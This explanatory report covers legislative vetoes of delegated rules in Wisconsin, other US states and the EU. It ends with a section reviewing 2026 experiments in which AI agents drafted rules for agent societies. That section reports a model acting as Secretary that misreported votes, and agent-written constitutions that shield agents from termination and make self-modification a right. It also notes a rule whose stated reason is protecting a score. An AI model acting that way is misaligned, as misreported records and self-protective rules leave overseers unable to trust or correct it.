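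| Repeated suspension | Rules in force | Nothing, since the committee could always suspend the rule again |

By then the committee had ten members, and a majority of those present could act. The court calculated that four members, or 3% of the Legislature, might be enough to stop a rule. For an ordinary objection or a suspension, the committee had to cite one of seven reasons. Some of these are legal tests like the ones at Westminster, such as a lack of statutory authority. But the committee could also object that a rule was arbitrary or imposed an undue hardship, which a member could say of almost any rule they disliked.

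### Two blocked rules

In 2019 and 2020 a Wisconsin licensing board for therapists and social workers proposed a rule treating conversion therapy, the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, as unprofessional conduct. Evers approved the rule in February 2020, and the committee objected that June. The rule took effect in December 2022, after the Legislature failed to pass a bill supporting the objection.

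About six weeks later the committee held a hearing. Twenty people supported the rule on behalf of nine organisations, and two people from two organisations asked the committee to suspend it. The committee voted six to four to suspend it. The suspension lasted until April 2024, when the session ended and the Legislature had again passed no bill. The court put the total delay at about three years, though its dates suggest nearly four.

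The bills were supposed to bring the whole Legislature into the decision, but the law didn't require a vote on them. Republicans controlled both chambers and could have passed the bills, but Evers could then have vetoed them. Republicans had little reason to try, because a bill left without a vote until the end of the session blocked the rule for just as long.

The second rule updated the commercial building code, including its standards on fire safety and access for disabled people. The agency had finished its work by May 2023. In September the committee objected indefinitely. It said the rule was arbitrary and conflicted with state law and legislative intent, and it criticized the rule's economic analysis. Adam Neylon, the committee's Republican co-chair, told Schultz that the update went "far above and beyond legislative intent". The update was still not in force when the court ruled nearly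 two years later.

The court's majority did not count the rules the committee had let through, so these cases don't give a block rate. Schultz reports that Democrats complain the committee also blocked rules on absentee voting and on safe levels of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. If the committee had blocked only those four rules while agencies completed a thousand others, it would still have blocked about one in 250, several times the minimum rate for the Australian Senate. The committee needed no floor time in either chamber, and for most of this period it faced a governor of the other party.

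### Evers v. Marklein

Evers sued in October 2023. The Wisconsin Supreme Court took the case directly, without a trial, and ruled on 8 July 2025. Chief Justice Jill Karofsky's majority opinion adopted the *Chadha* test, under which legislators can change the legal rights or duties of people outside the legislature only by enacting a law.

The committee clearly failed this test when it suspended a rule in force, because therapists could then do something their licensing board had forbidden. A rule that has not taken effect is a harder case. Justice White had argued in *Chadha* that a veto at that stage leaves the law as it was. Karofsky answered that the committee had still changed the agencies' position, because it kept them from carrying out their statutory duty to make rules. She applied the same reasoning to the automatic pause, although it might last only 30 days, because "the constitution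 does not contemplate temporary violations of its provisions". This view is strict, since *Chadha* approved of waiting periods, though not of any that a committee could extend.

To reach this result, Karofsky's majority had to overrule *Martinez*, a 1992 decision. A state labour department rule had let employers pay some migrant workers less than the minimum wage. The committee suspended the rule for three months and voted to change its wording to protect workers who moved between harvests. The court upheld the suspension, mainly because only a new law could have made it permanent. Karofsky's majority also overruled the part of a 2020 decision in which the court reasoned that if one three-month suspension was lawful, two must be.

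Reports of the 2025 vote differ because one justice agreed with only part of the result. Karofsky and Justices Ann Walsh Bradley, Rebecca Dallet and Janet Protasiewicz struck down all five powers by 4–3, the figure in Hamilton Consulting's *Separation of Powers and Rulemaking Dispute Continues*. Justice Brian Hagedorn agreed only that the committee had acted unconstitutionally when it objected indefinitely to the building code, so the vote on that point was 5–2. The Office of Governor Tony Evers gave 5–2 as the vote for the whole decision. Justices Annette Ziegler and Rebecca Grassl Bradley dissented in full.

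Hagedorn thought the court could have decided the case under *Martinez*. The conversion therapy rule was back in force, so that part of the case needed no decision. Under that precedent, the indefinite objection failed because it never required a vote on a bill, the safeguard that had led the court to uphold the suspension in 1992. The Legislature's lawyer seemed to concede the point at the hearing. Such a ruling would have left the committee with the ordinary objection and the suspension, and so with most of the power it had used against the therapy rule.

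He also accused the majority of contradicting itself by treating rulemaking as executive work when the committee blocked a rule in advance, but as lawmaking when it suspended one afterwards. The majority can probably answer this, because its test depends only on whether legislators changed someone's rights or duties, and an agency's duties count as much as a therapist's. It is harder to answer his other objection, that the ruling lets the executive change people's rights without passing a law but forbids legislators to do the same. White had made this complaint in 1983, and Karofsky's opinion set it aside because neither side had asked the court to consider whether rulemaking itself was constitutional.

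Rebecca Grassl Bradley thought the court should have asked that question. In her view, Wisconsin's constitution bars the Legislature from handing lawmaking to agencies, but if the court lets it do so, the court should also enforce the conditions the Legislature attached. Ziegler called the result a "grave constitutional imbalance" and noted that it favoured a branch that Democrats then controlled. Hagedorn had observed at the hearing that legislators had passed many laws on the understanding that the committee would review the resulting rules.

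The dissenters' best argument is the one about the bargain. Karofsky replied that the Legislature can still narrow or withdraw any power it has delegated, but doing so requires a bill, which the governor may veto. Members of Congress refused a similar offer from Roosevelt in 1937 because he could have vetoed such a bill.

### After the ruling

Grosz (2025), a lawyer for the Legislature, pointed out in a brief written for it, *Evers v. Marklein II*, that the court had not decided whether the specialist committees could still hold up a rule for their 60 days. He suggested that agencies keep waiting for the committees, because anyone may challenge a rule that an agency made by the wrong procedure, and a court must strike it down.

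In August 2025 Wisconsin Governor Tony Evers told agencies not to wait for legislative committees to finish reviewing their rules. The agencies sent 27 rules to the Legislative Reference Bureau, the non-partisan office that publishes them. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, these included a wolf management plan and water quality standards that legislators had first received in 2023. The bureau's director told the Wisconsin Examiner (*Fight over rulemaking power escalates after Evers bypasses Legislature*) that the specialist committees had not finished reviewing 13 of the rules. *GOP lawmakers direct Legislative Reference Bureau not to publish Evers’ rules* (Spears, 2025) reported that on 22 August a committee of legislative leaders voted along party lines to order the bureau not to publish such rules.

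Evers sued again and won. Judge Nia Trammell of the Dane County Circuit Court held that agencies can publish a rule before the committees finish reviewing it, and that a pause of up to sixty days would be unconstitutional, as the longer ones were (Urban Milwaukee's *Evers Wins Another Battle Over Agency Rulemaking* (2026)). The Republican Assembly speaker did not immediately say whether he would appeal.

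Legislators looked for other ways to control the agencies. Neylon told Schultz that Republicans were already writing more detailed bills that left agencies fewer rules to make. After an earlier ruling ended another committee's power to hold up purchases of conservation land, Republicans left the land programme out of the 2025–27 budget. They also passed bills that would have required agencies to readopt every rule within seven years or let it expire, and to offset the cost of new rules. Evers vetoed these in March 2026, saying legislators wanted to go back to "indefinitely obstructing the People's Work" (Wisconsin Examiner's *Evers Vetoes GOP Bills to Limit Rulemaking, Bar ‘Rights of Nature’* (2026)).

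The following month Evers sued over another veto, a requirement that the finance committee consent before the state's lawyers can settle certain lawsuits (Urban Milwaukee's *Evers Sues GOP-Controlled Joint Finance Committee. Again* (2026)). Opponents of the rule banning conversion therapy cited the US Constitution and asked Evers to lift the ban after the US Supreme Court ruled for a therapist who had challenged a similar ban in Colorado. He refused.

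In November 2026 Democrats won Wisconsin's governorship and both legislative chambers, by 18 seats to 15 in the Senate and 53 to 46 in the Assembly on preliminary results. Howard Marklein, the senator named in the case, lost his seat (WUWM's *Democrats flip Wisconsin Legislature, setting up single-party control* (2026)). From January the same party will control the agencies and the legislature that reviews their rules, so the joint committee would probably block very little even if it still had its old powers.

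### Other states

State courts interpret their own constitutions, so they did not have to follow *Chadha*. Courts in West Virginia and New Jersey had already struck down legislative vetoes in 1981 and 1982, and Missouri's adopted *Chadha*'s reasoning in 1997. In *Mead v. Arnell* (1990), however, Idaho's Supreme Court accepted the argument of White's dissent in *Chadha* and let the legislature reject agency rules. Unlike Wisconsin's veto, Idaho's requires a resolution of both chambers. Idaho's voters added the veto power to the state constitution in 2016.

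In 1992, New Jersey's voters reversed their court's ruling with a constitutional amendment that set out a slower procedure. Both chambers must first pass a resolution explaining that a rule does not match the legislature's intent. The agency then has 30 days to amend or withdraw the rule. If it does neither, the chambers can hold a hearing and block the rule by a second vote, without the governor's signature. The agency therefore learns what the objection is while it can still change the rule, unlike a federal agency whose rule Congress disapproves.

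Illinois's Joint Committee on Administrative Rules can still block rules. It has twelve members, divided equally between the parties and between the chambers. Eight of them can prohibit a rule, and the prohibition becomes permanent unless both chambers vote to lift it within 180 days. In 2007 the committee rejected a rule by Governor Rod Blagojevich that expanded a state health insurance programme. He expanded the programme anyway, and legislators included this among their reasons for impeaching him in 2009. In May 2020 the state avoided a committee vote by withdrawing a rule that would have allowed criminal charges against businesses that broke pandemic restrictions.

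Other states have turned to requiring legislative approval of rules, which satisfies the *Chadha* test if the legislature approves the rule by passing a bill. West Virginia adopted this method for most of its important rules after its court struck down the committee veto. Florida has required approval since 2010, and Kansas since 2024, for rules that would cost more than $1 million over five years. The Wisconsin act that created the indefinite objection also requires a bill for rules costing $10 million or more over two years, and the 2025 ruling left that requirement in place. A cost threshold limits the number of votes, but it gives agencies a reason to underestimate costs or split an expensive rule into cheaper ones.

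A broad approval requirement can backfire badly, as Idaho's did in 2019 when it gave the governor more control over the state's rules than the legislature had. Idaho's rules expire every year unless the legislature renews them, usually in a single bill. That year the chambers quarrelled and adjourned without passing it, so the entire administrative code was due to lapse. Governor Brad Little reissued most of it on his own authority and dropped the parts he thought unnecessary.

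### Rule by a few legislators

Eight law professors argued in a brief to the Wisconsin court that an unrepresentative committee should not make binding policy for a whole state. The State Democracy Research Initiative's *Evers v. Marklein II* (2024), which summarises the brief, adds that Wisconsin was an outlier in how much veto power it gave a committee. Josh Kaul, the state's Democratic attorney general, welcomed the end of a system in which "a small group of legislators" could block rules indefinitely (Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Comments on Wisconsin Supreme Court Decision* (2025)).

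A small committee is also easier for an interest group to capture. A company that wanted to stop the sugar rule in Wisconsin might have needed to persuade only four people. The clearest sign of such influence is that one of the seven grounds for objection applied only to home building, and let the committee object if a rule would add more than $1,000 to the cost of a house. The hearing on conversion therapy is weaker evidence. The committee sided with two organisations against nine, but its members may simply have agreed with the two. In the *Martinez* case, however, the committee sided with migrant workers against a rule that benefited their employers.

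Neylon replies that without the committee, agency heads could become a "super-legislature" with no oversight. This exaggerates, since an elected governor approves each rule twice and people can challenge it in court. But the governor appoints many of the people who write the rules, and a court won't strike down a lawful rule for being unwise. Legislators who dislike a rule now have to pass a bill that the same governor can veto. The committee's defenders are right that it was the only check legislators could use against a governor who disagreed with them.

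It was still a poor check because it let a few members block a rule without a vote by their colleagues. The 1966 version was better. Suspending a rule took six votes out of nine, the committee could do so only once, and the defeat of a bill on the suspension was final. A deadline for the vote on the bill would have improved it further, since under the old law a bill could wait for months. The Illinois committee has a different protection. It needs eight of its twelve votes to block a rule, including at least two from each party, so neither party can use the committee alone to obstruct a governor.

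## European Union: objections to delegated acts

The European Commission cannot rely on a party majority to protect its rules, as a governor or prime minister often can. Its delegated acts go to the European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the 27 member states sit. The Commission controls neither institution, and either can block a delegated act alone. Between 2010 and April 2017 they blocked eight out of 545, a far larger share than the UK Parliament, the Australian Senate or the US Congress seems to block.

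### What Article 290 allows

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in force since December 2009, lets an EU law give the Commission power to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of that law. The essential elements must stay in the law itself, which must also define the aims, content, scope and duration of the power. Under a food-labelling law, for example, the Commission could choose the type size of the sugar figure, but legislators would have to decide whether companies must label food at all. People often disagree about which elements are essential.

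A delegated act normally cannot take effect until the period for objecting ends. The parent law sets this period, which is usually two months (Gallinella 2025, *Executive Accountability in Times of Crisis*), and Parliament or the Council can often extend it to four. If the Commission sent the sugar rule to Parliament and the Council on 20 July, they would have until 20 September to object, or 20 November with an extension, and shops could keep their old labels until then. The Parliament of Australia study recommended this kind of delay.

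Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, currently 361 of 720, so abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against the objection. The Council needs a qualified majority, which here means at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Neither institution has to give a legal reason, and neither can change the text or strike out individual provisions. The treaty does not prevent the Commission from submitting the same act again.

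Parliament or the Council can also revoke the delegation itself by the same majorities, but this is a much blunter power. If Parliament revoked the Commission's power over food labels, existing labelling rules would normally stay in force, but the Commission could no longer correct even a type size that everyone agreed was wrong. There is no well-known case of either institution revoking a delegation.

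Some laws include an urgency procedure for exceptional circumstances. The act takes effect at once, and the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. Gallinella lists about twenty delegated acts that responded to the Covid-19 pandemic. Ten used the urgency procedure, and some took effect within two weeks of the start of negotiations. For six, Parliament or the Council announced early that it would not object, so the act could take effect before the objection period ended. Neither institution objected to any of the acts.

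Parliament can give this early clearance by default. In April 2024 its civil liberties committee recommended not opposing one act, and the recommendation would stand unless a political group or enough MEPs objected within 24 hours, according to Parliament's record of the sitting.

The Commission writes roughly a thousand implementing acts a year and a little over a hundred delegated acts. Article 291 provides for implementing acts where a law needs uniform conditions across the EU, and they may not amend or supplement the law. Committees of officials from the member states vote on the drafts. MEPs can object, but the Commission does not have to do what they ask. In February 2016, MEPs objected to the approval of three genetically modified soybeans, according to EU Reporter's *#EuropeanParliament Getting details right*, a republished Parliament article. Legislators choose between the two kinds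 of act when they write the parent law, and their choice determines whether Parliament can block the result, although the distinction between the two is unclear.

### Eight objections to 545 acts

Kaeding (2017), in *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, counted the delegated acts that the Commission submitted from December 2009 to April 2017 and the attempts to block them. Of the laws that legislators passed, 270 (44%) allowed delegated acts, and these contained 1,487 paragraphs granting powers to the Commission.

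The table shows his count alongside an earlier one by Kaeding and Stack, which also covers an older veto procedure that legislators introduced in 2006. Under that procedure, an objection had to rest on one of three legal grounds.

| | Parliament | Council |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated acts blocked, December 2009 to April 2017 | 6 | 2 |
| Share of the 545 submitted | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Measures blocked under the older procedure, 2006–2016 | 8 | 12 |

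MEPs tried to block 33 delegated acts. Sixteen motions failed in committee, ten of them on farm payments and farm markets. The full Parliament voted on the other 17, rejecting eleven and passing six.

The Council first blocked a delegated act in 2013. The act covered access to a restricted service of Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, and governments wanted more freedom to decide how their own authorities would run it. In 2014 the Council blocked a second act, on the format of data on research spending.

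Parliament and the Council blocked about one delegated act in 70. The Australian Senate disallows at least one instrument in 1,200, and the UK rate for negative instruments was about one in 18,000. But the EU puts most of its routine rules into implementing acts, which neither Parliament nor the Council can block, while the British and Australian figures include many minor rules. If the Commission adopted about 7,000 implementing acts in Kaeding's period, the two institutions blocked about one in 900 of its delegated and implementing acts combined, which is close to the Australian rate and still far above the British one.

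The Commission adopts more than a hundred delegated acts a year, so it has probably adopted about a thousand since April 2017. Objections have remained occasional. In 2019 the Council blocked a list of countries with a high risk of money laundering, which included Saudi Arabia, and an act on wireless communication between vehicles. Parliament blocked one act in 2022 and another in 2024.

### Four votes in Parliament

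| Subject of the act | Date of vote | For objecting | Against | Abstained | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baby food | January 2016 | 393 | 305 | 12 | 376 | Blocked |
| Fisheries fund | Early 2022 | 368 | 297 | 33 | 353 | Blocked |
| Gas and nuclear power | July 2022 | 278 | 328 | 33 | 353 | Took effect |
| Nanomaterials in food | April 2024 | 388 | 188 | 47 | 353 | Blocked |

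MEPs blocked the baby-food act because they thought it allowed too much sugar. Sugar could provide up to 30% of a food's energy, three times the share that the World Health Organization recommends. But their objection left in force a 2006 directive with much the same limit, so manufacturers did not have to cut the sugar. MEPs could reject the Commission's limit but could not set a lower one themselves, which would have required a new act from the Commission or a new law.

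The fisheries case concerned grants to fishing businesses. The 2021 law on the EU's fisheries fund barred businesses that commit serious offences from applying for them, and let the Commission decide how many penalty points would trigger the bar and how long it would last, with a minimum of one year. Under the previous rules, nine points meant a bar of twelve months. The Commission's new act set a bar of two months for each point. A business with only seven points could be barred for fourteen months at its second infringement.

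Parltrack (2022), a site that republishes Parliament's records, reports that MEPs found this disproportionate. They suggested one month per point for the first two infringements in certain cases. Seven points would then mean seven months, less than the year the law required, so the Commission probably couldn't have adopted the suggestion as it stood. MEPs sought softer rules this time, and their objection passed with 15 votes to spare.

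The act on gas and nuclear power drew the most public attention. The EU's "taxonomy" lists the economic activities that investors may describe as environmentally sustainable. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to add some gas and nuclear projects, under conditions. Opponents argued that the decision was too political for a delegated act. Parliament's economic and environment committees voted 76 to 62 in June to object, but the full Parliament rejected the objection in July.

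The opponents were 75 votes short of the majority they needed, and would also have lost an ordinary majority vote by 50. The Council was even less likely to block the act, because France and several other governments wanted nuclear power or gas on the list. The act applied from January 2023. Austria asked the EU's General Court to annul it, and the court dismissed the case in September 2025.

The Commission wanted to change the definition of nanomaterials that decides which ingredients companies must mark "[nano]" on food labels. The new definition would cover an ingredient only if at least half of its particles were smaller than 100 nanometres, and it would exclude particles that are not solid, such as droplets in an emulsion. Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) sets out MEPs' objections. The EU's food safety authority had recommended considering a lower threshold,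 such as 10%, because scientists were still unsure how safe these materials are. France already read the existing definition more strictly than the Commission proposed.

The Commission submitted the act on 14 March 2024. MEPs tabled a motion objecting to it on 18 April and passed the motion on 24 April, in their last session before the European elections. The objection took effect, though Parltrack at first showed the act as entering into force before correcting the entry to "delegated act rejected".

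MEPs have twice blocked a definition of engineered nanomaterials. The first time, in 2014, is also the first entry in Kaeding's list of Parliament's objections. The Commission could lawfully have resubmitted the same text the next day, but ten years later it still had not got a new definition past MEPs.

### Why objections are rare

An MEP who wants to block a delegated act has to understand a technical text, win over a committee, get the motion onto the agenda and assemble a majority of the whole Parliament. They normally have at most four months to do this, though some laws allow longer. Kaeding notes that MEPs and committees have few staff to help. In the nanomaterials vote, 623 MEPs took part, so the motion needed the support of 57% of them.

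It is hard to tell how much the high threshold matters. Three of the four motions in the table cleared it, and the fourth, on gas and nuclear, would have failed even without it. But these are well-known cases, and Kaeding does not say whether any of the eleven defeated motions had more votes for than against. The threshold may also discourage MEPs from tabling motions. They object more readily to implementing acts, where an ordinary majority is enough and the Commission can ignore the result. They had done so more than eighty times by about 2024, often over genetically modified crops. Many MEPs oppose those crops on principle, which may explain some of the difference.

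Kaeding found that Parliament objects to delegated acts more often than the Council does. He had expected the opposite, because 27 governments can reach agreement more easily than several hundred MEPs. The likeliest explanation is that governments deal with their objections earlier. In a 2016 agreement with Parliament and the Council, the Commission promised to consult experts from every member state while drafting delegated acts, which it had already been doing less formally. A government that dislikes a draft can therefore say so before the Commission adopts the act. Parliament receives the same papers and may send experts to the same meetings, but it rarely sends anyone, and those it does send are staff, not MEPs.

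MEPs can also get concessions by threatening to object. In February 2016, weeks after the baby-food vote, they considered a measure that temporarily raised the limits on nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars. Parliament let it through after the Commission promised to include a clause for reviewing the limits, according to EU Reporter, and the higher limits took effect. EU Reporter calls the measure a delegated act, but it is missing from Kaeding's list of attempted objections and probably went through the older procedure, which also gave Parliament a veto.

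Kaeding describes two similar cases. One parliamentary committee drafted an objection about animal testing, and another committee drafted one about seat belts for children on aeroplanes. Both dropped their drafts before a vote once the Commission indicated it would take their changes into account in a later revision. These promises had the same weakness as Australian ministers' undertakings, because the disputed text stayed in force until the Commission acted.

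Parliament's committee on economic and monetary affairs routinely applies this kind of pressure. About once a month, its members publicly discuss one or two delegated acts chosen by the political groups. Three EU financial agencies draft many of these acts after public consultations, and the Commission must consult them again before it makes substantial changes. That gives MEPs a chance to intervene, using what companies and other interested groups have told them. Kaeding compares the formal veto to a "nuclear weapon" that strengthens MEPs in these talks even if they never use it.

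Kaeding and Stack conclude that the veto probably matters most through informal bargaining. The evidence shows that such bargaining happens, but not how often, because much of it is private. They also leave open whether private bargaining makes the Commission more accountable or mainly helps interest groups, which can lobby a few MEPs behind the scenes.

Gallinella is more sceptical. She thinks the lack of objections to the Covid-19 acts shows either that legislators trust the Commission or that the institutions have fallen into "bureaucratic collusion". Her cases fit a third explanation at least as well, that most of the acts were technical and everybody wanted them quickly. Some extended or relaxed existing deadlines and requirements, and it would have been odd for MEPs to fight over those during a pandemic.

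### Complaints about volume

Some legislators now complain that the EU overuses these acts. The European Commission (2026) replied to a Parliament resolution that repeated the French Senate's concern about "the excessive use of implementing or delegated acts". In 2026 MEPs adopted another resolution, on better law-making, by 493 votes to 92, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *European Union regulatory fitness and subsidiarity and proportionality* (2026). A European Parliament summary, apparently of the same resolution, says that delegated and implementing acts should be limited to technical matters and asks for clear deadlines that give Parliament and the Council enough time for "meaningful and effective scrutiny".

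The Commission has mainly responded by promising fewer acts. In a later reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) said it had reviewed the delegated and implementing acts due in 2026 and "deprioritised" 30% of them. It also promised to assess the effects of acts likely to have a significant impact, and said laws should grant it no more powers than necessary.

Fewer acts would leave MEPs more time for each one, but the Commission decided which acts to postpone, and legislators may have wanted some of them. The promise also doesn't address the staff shortage. Gallinella recommends giving Parliament and the Council more resources to examine delegated acts, with regular reviews and formal debates.

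Parliament and the Council could solve part of the problem themselves by allowing more time in the parent laws, which they write. The AI Act of 2024 gives them three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three.

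## Rules written by groups of AI agents: experiments and proposals

People wrote all the delegated rules described so far, though legislators never read many of them. In 2026 researchers published three experiments in which AI systems wrote rules for AI agents, and one proposal for using such rules in real buildings. The experiments were simulations, and nobody outside them had to follow the rules. None of the four papers reports a case of people vetoing rules that agents had made, and there is probably no long record of this anywhere yet.

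Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that nobody has yet built a full society of AI agents. They define a society as a large number of agents that interact over a long time under shared rules, decide for themselves, and pursue their own or their users' goals, even when those goals conflict. Agents that plan, write and check code for one customer are not a society, because they all serve the same goal. An earlier simulation had 10,000 agents, but its designers fixed the rules. The three rule-writing experiments used groups of six or seven agents.

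### Rules found by automatic search

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, looked for rules that would help agents cooperate in a simple game. Six agents, each run by a language model, move around a 36-square board for forty turns. Three gather wood for a shelter, and three gather stone and gems for a market. All six can also send messages, attack or steal. Every ten turns the game removes the agent that has contributed least, so at most two are left at the end. An agent can save itself by working harder or by harming a rival.

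The researchers give the agents a "constitution", a short list of rules in plain English, ranked by priority. They then score the game:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is how much of the two projects the agents complete, survival is the share of agents left, and conflict rises with the number of attacks and thefts. The score cannot fall below zero, and because only two of the six agents ever remain, it cannot exceed 0.6.

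A search program began with rules that encouraged sabotage and hoarding. In each round, a language model received a set of rules with its score and wrote a new version, which the program tested in two games. The program ran for thirty rounds on three pools of rule sets, and copied the best sets from one pool to another every five rounds. In total, it tested roughly 90 new rule sets in about 180 games. The researchers then compared the best set with three others, over ten games each.

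| Rules | Score | Productivity | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage rivals, hoard, protect yourself | 0.000 | 26% | 10% |
| Be helpful, harmless and honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62% |
| Written in one attempt by Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model | 0.332 | 51% | 55% |
| Found by the search | 0.556 | 91% | 1% |

The winning set had seven rules. Under the first, an agent carrying anything its team needed had to deposit it at once. The others included rules on which material to fetch next and when a find was big enough to announce, and they allowed attacks only in response to an attack. These rules left the agents little to discuss, whereas under the "be honest" rule, agents holding wood would spend a turn announcing where they had found it.

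Kumar and colleagues report that the evolved rules scored 123% higher than "human-designed" ones, but the human-designed rules were three general principles that nobody had adapted to the game in detail. A person who knew the game and could test 90 drafts might well have found the deposit rule too. Claude knew how the game worked but had only one attempt. The study is therefore good evidence for testing rules repeatedly, but weak evidence that people write worse rules than machines.

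The figures also don't quite fit the stated settings. Three agents taking one action a turn have at most 120 actions in total, but the shelter needs 150 units of wood, gathered one at a time. They could not have completed 91% of the work under those settings, so the ranking deserves more trust than the exact scores.

Only the search program, not the agents, could change the rules, and it did so between games. People chose the scoring formula that determined what counted as a good rule, but no human approved the final rules. A reviewer would have found them easy to read, since each is only a few sentences long. The last rule might have caused concern, because its reason for telling agents to avoid conflict is that "Minimizing conflict protects score". An agent that avoids attacking for that reason might attack where nobody keeps score. But the reviewer could not have learned from the text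 whether the rules worked, or that the search had fitted them to a game that removes its least productive player.

### Agents that vote on their own rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), by three members of the same team, then compared rules found by a search with rules that the agents wrote themselves. It used three games: a longer version of the gathering game, a trading game and a "public goods" game. In the public goods game, each agent receives ten tokens a round and decides how many to pay into a shared pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally among the agents still in the game. If all six pay in everything, each gets 15 tokens back. An agent that pays nothing while the other five pay everything ends up with 22.5. Agents can also spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the victim. Every ten rounds the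 game removes the poorest agent.

Some groups played without rules, and others played under a fixed set that the search had found. The rest started with a blank constitution, and every ten turns each of their agents could propose up to two amendments, with a written justification for each. The agents then voted without debate, giving reasons for their votes, and a proposal passed if more voted for it than against. The table gives average scores over ten runs.

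| Game | No rules | Rules the agents voted for | Rules found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | 0.257 | 0.319 | 0.458 |
| Trading | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.438 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1.5 | 0.336 | 0.376 | 0.472 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 1 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| Public goods, pool multiplied by 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The search did clearly better in the gathering game and in the standard public goods game. In trading, the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Voting did better than having no rules in the public goods game, but its gain in the gathering game could also be due to chance.

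The last two rows show results after the researchers lowered the multiplier but kept the rules that the search had found for a multiplier of 1.5. At 0.75 the pool shrinks, so every token an agent contributes destroys value, but the fixed rules still required every agent to contribute all ten. The voting agents knew the new multiplier and scored highest. Niranjani and colleagues take this as a sign that self-government adapts better. The voting agents did beat the fixed rules, but agents with no rules also beat them and came within 0.023 of the voting agents' score, so most of the adaptation seems to have come from agents playing sensibly once no outdated rule stopped them.

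The search produced a rule that agents should spend a token to punish anyone who contributed less than ten. In thirty runs, the voting agents never adopted anything like it, and the researchers argue that a self-governing group is reluctant to punish its own members. The evidence is weaker than thirty runs suggests, because only the ten runs of the public goods game had a move designed for punishment, although agents could attack each other in the gathering game. The published tally also covers the rules in the final constitutions, so it might miss a proposal that the agents voted down. The paper reports no spending on punishment in any public goods run. The threat may have been enough, but it seems likelier that the agents simply obeyed the rule that told them to contribute everything.

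The agents tended to vote for rules that resembled real regulations. The final set included penalties to be imposed by some authority in 29 of the 30 runs, and a minimum contribution in 27. One public goods group adopted rules for an emergency relief fund and a scheme to redistribute 5% of communal wealth to the poorest quarter of players whenever inequality passed a threshold. But the game had no fund and no official to run the scheme. The agents read the rules and decided for themselves how to act.

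They voted eight times in each gathering game and four times in each of the others. The paper does not give the number of amendments that passed, but some final rules are clearly revisions of earlier ones. One group, for example, had raised its redistribution pool to 12% and let agents draw on it for longer. A run took 1.5 to 2.5 hours, so there was a vote roughly every 10 to 40 minutes.

No human approved any of these rules, which bound the agents as soon as voting ended. A human reviewer could have read every proposal and its justification, and every vote and the reason for it. That is a fuller record than a US subcommittee leaves when it tells an agency to drop a plan. The reviewer might still have approved the relief fund without realising that the game had no way to pay it out.

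### Constitutions drafted by debate

In *Can AI agents make law?* (October 2026), Ricaud and Galushko tested whether AI agents could draft a constitution for an imaginary nation of AI agents. They ran forty sessions with models from six developers. In each session a single model played every part: five debaters with different outlooks, such as a Libertarian and a Communitarian, and a neutral Secretary. Half the sessions also included an authoritarian called the Hegemon.

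Each debater proposed three or four articles. The debaters then commented on the pooled proposals and made final arguments. After the Secretary wrote the draft, the debaters voted for or against each clause. The researchers analysed the text as drafted, including any clauses the debaters had voted down. The forty drafts contained 627 clauses.

Ricaud and Galushko judged these constitutions only as texts, because no agents ever operated under them. They first sorted the clauses by theme, with help from another AI model. The constitutions from all forty sessions prohibited "digital slavery", and nearly all protected agents from arbitrary termination. Otherwise, their content varied greatly between models. The model from the Chinese company Z-AI devoted half its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while OpenAI's devoted 12%. Two human coders who sorted a sample of 100 clauses agreed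 on 64% of them, so the finer distinctions between themes are uncertain.

The researchers then measured how much each clause differed from human law. A program converted the clauses, 187 national constitutions and several treaties and digital-rights laws into lists of numbers, giving similar passages similar numbers, and compared each clause with the closest passages. One clause stood out from both the constitutions and the digital-rights laws. It limited the computing power that agents could use to copy themselves, and required 70% of the agents acting as "resource-stewards" to approve most copying. The researchers acknowledge that the measure reflects vocabulary as much as ideas, so a clause can look original because it uses technical words.

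Ricaud and Galushko's close reading of clauses on four subjects is more informative. Of 86 clauses about ending an agent, only 18 specified who could do it, and 27 demanded due process or a fair judgment without naming a judge. Of 49 clauses about agents modifying themselves, 41 made self-modification a right. No session distinguished between learning from experience and rewriting one's own objectives. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that the agents can help human drafters but cannot replace them. Westminster's committee on statutory instruments would probably report the failure to name a judge, either as a drafting fault or as a provision whose meaning needs explaining.

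A reviewer who saw only a finished constitution would have missed several faults in how the agents made it. The debater playing a digital rights expert supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a debater, more than twice anyone else's share, because its file came first alphabetically, so it always spoke first. The Hegemon's role was to oppose clauses, but with two of the models it voted for every one. With Z-AI's model it voted against 94% of them, though the researchers found no measurable effect on the text. The Secretary also misreported some votes.

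People appear in only 33 of the 627 clauses, partly because the instructions described humans as visitors to the agents' world or left them out of it. Two models wrote 27 of the 33. Ricaud and Galushko conclude that whoever sets up such an assembly has to ask for protections for people, because agents won't reliably add them.

No human ratified these constitutions, and they never took effect. But of everyone involved in the three experiments, the two researchers came closest to doing a reviewer's job. They stopped at forty sessions so that they could themselves read and check every draft, debate and vote report, all of which the models had produced in six days.

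### Two tiers of rules for buildings

Ghoroghi (2026) expects that landlords, tenants and energy networks will increasingly have AI agents acting for them in the same building. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* proposes two tiers of rules for such buildings. Agents could change an ordinary rule, such as the normal temperature range, if the parties it binds consented and the system logged the change. Changing an entrenched rule, such as an absolute limit of 28 degrees in occupied rooms, would require notice, the consent of every class of party and a human's approval.

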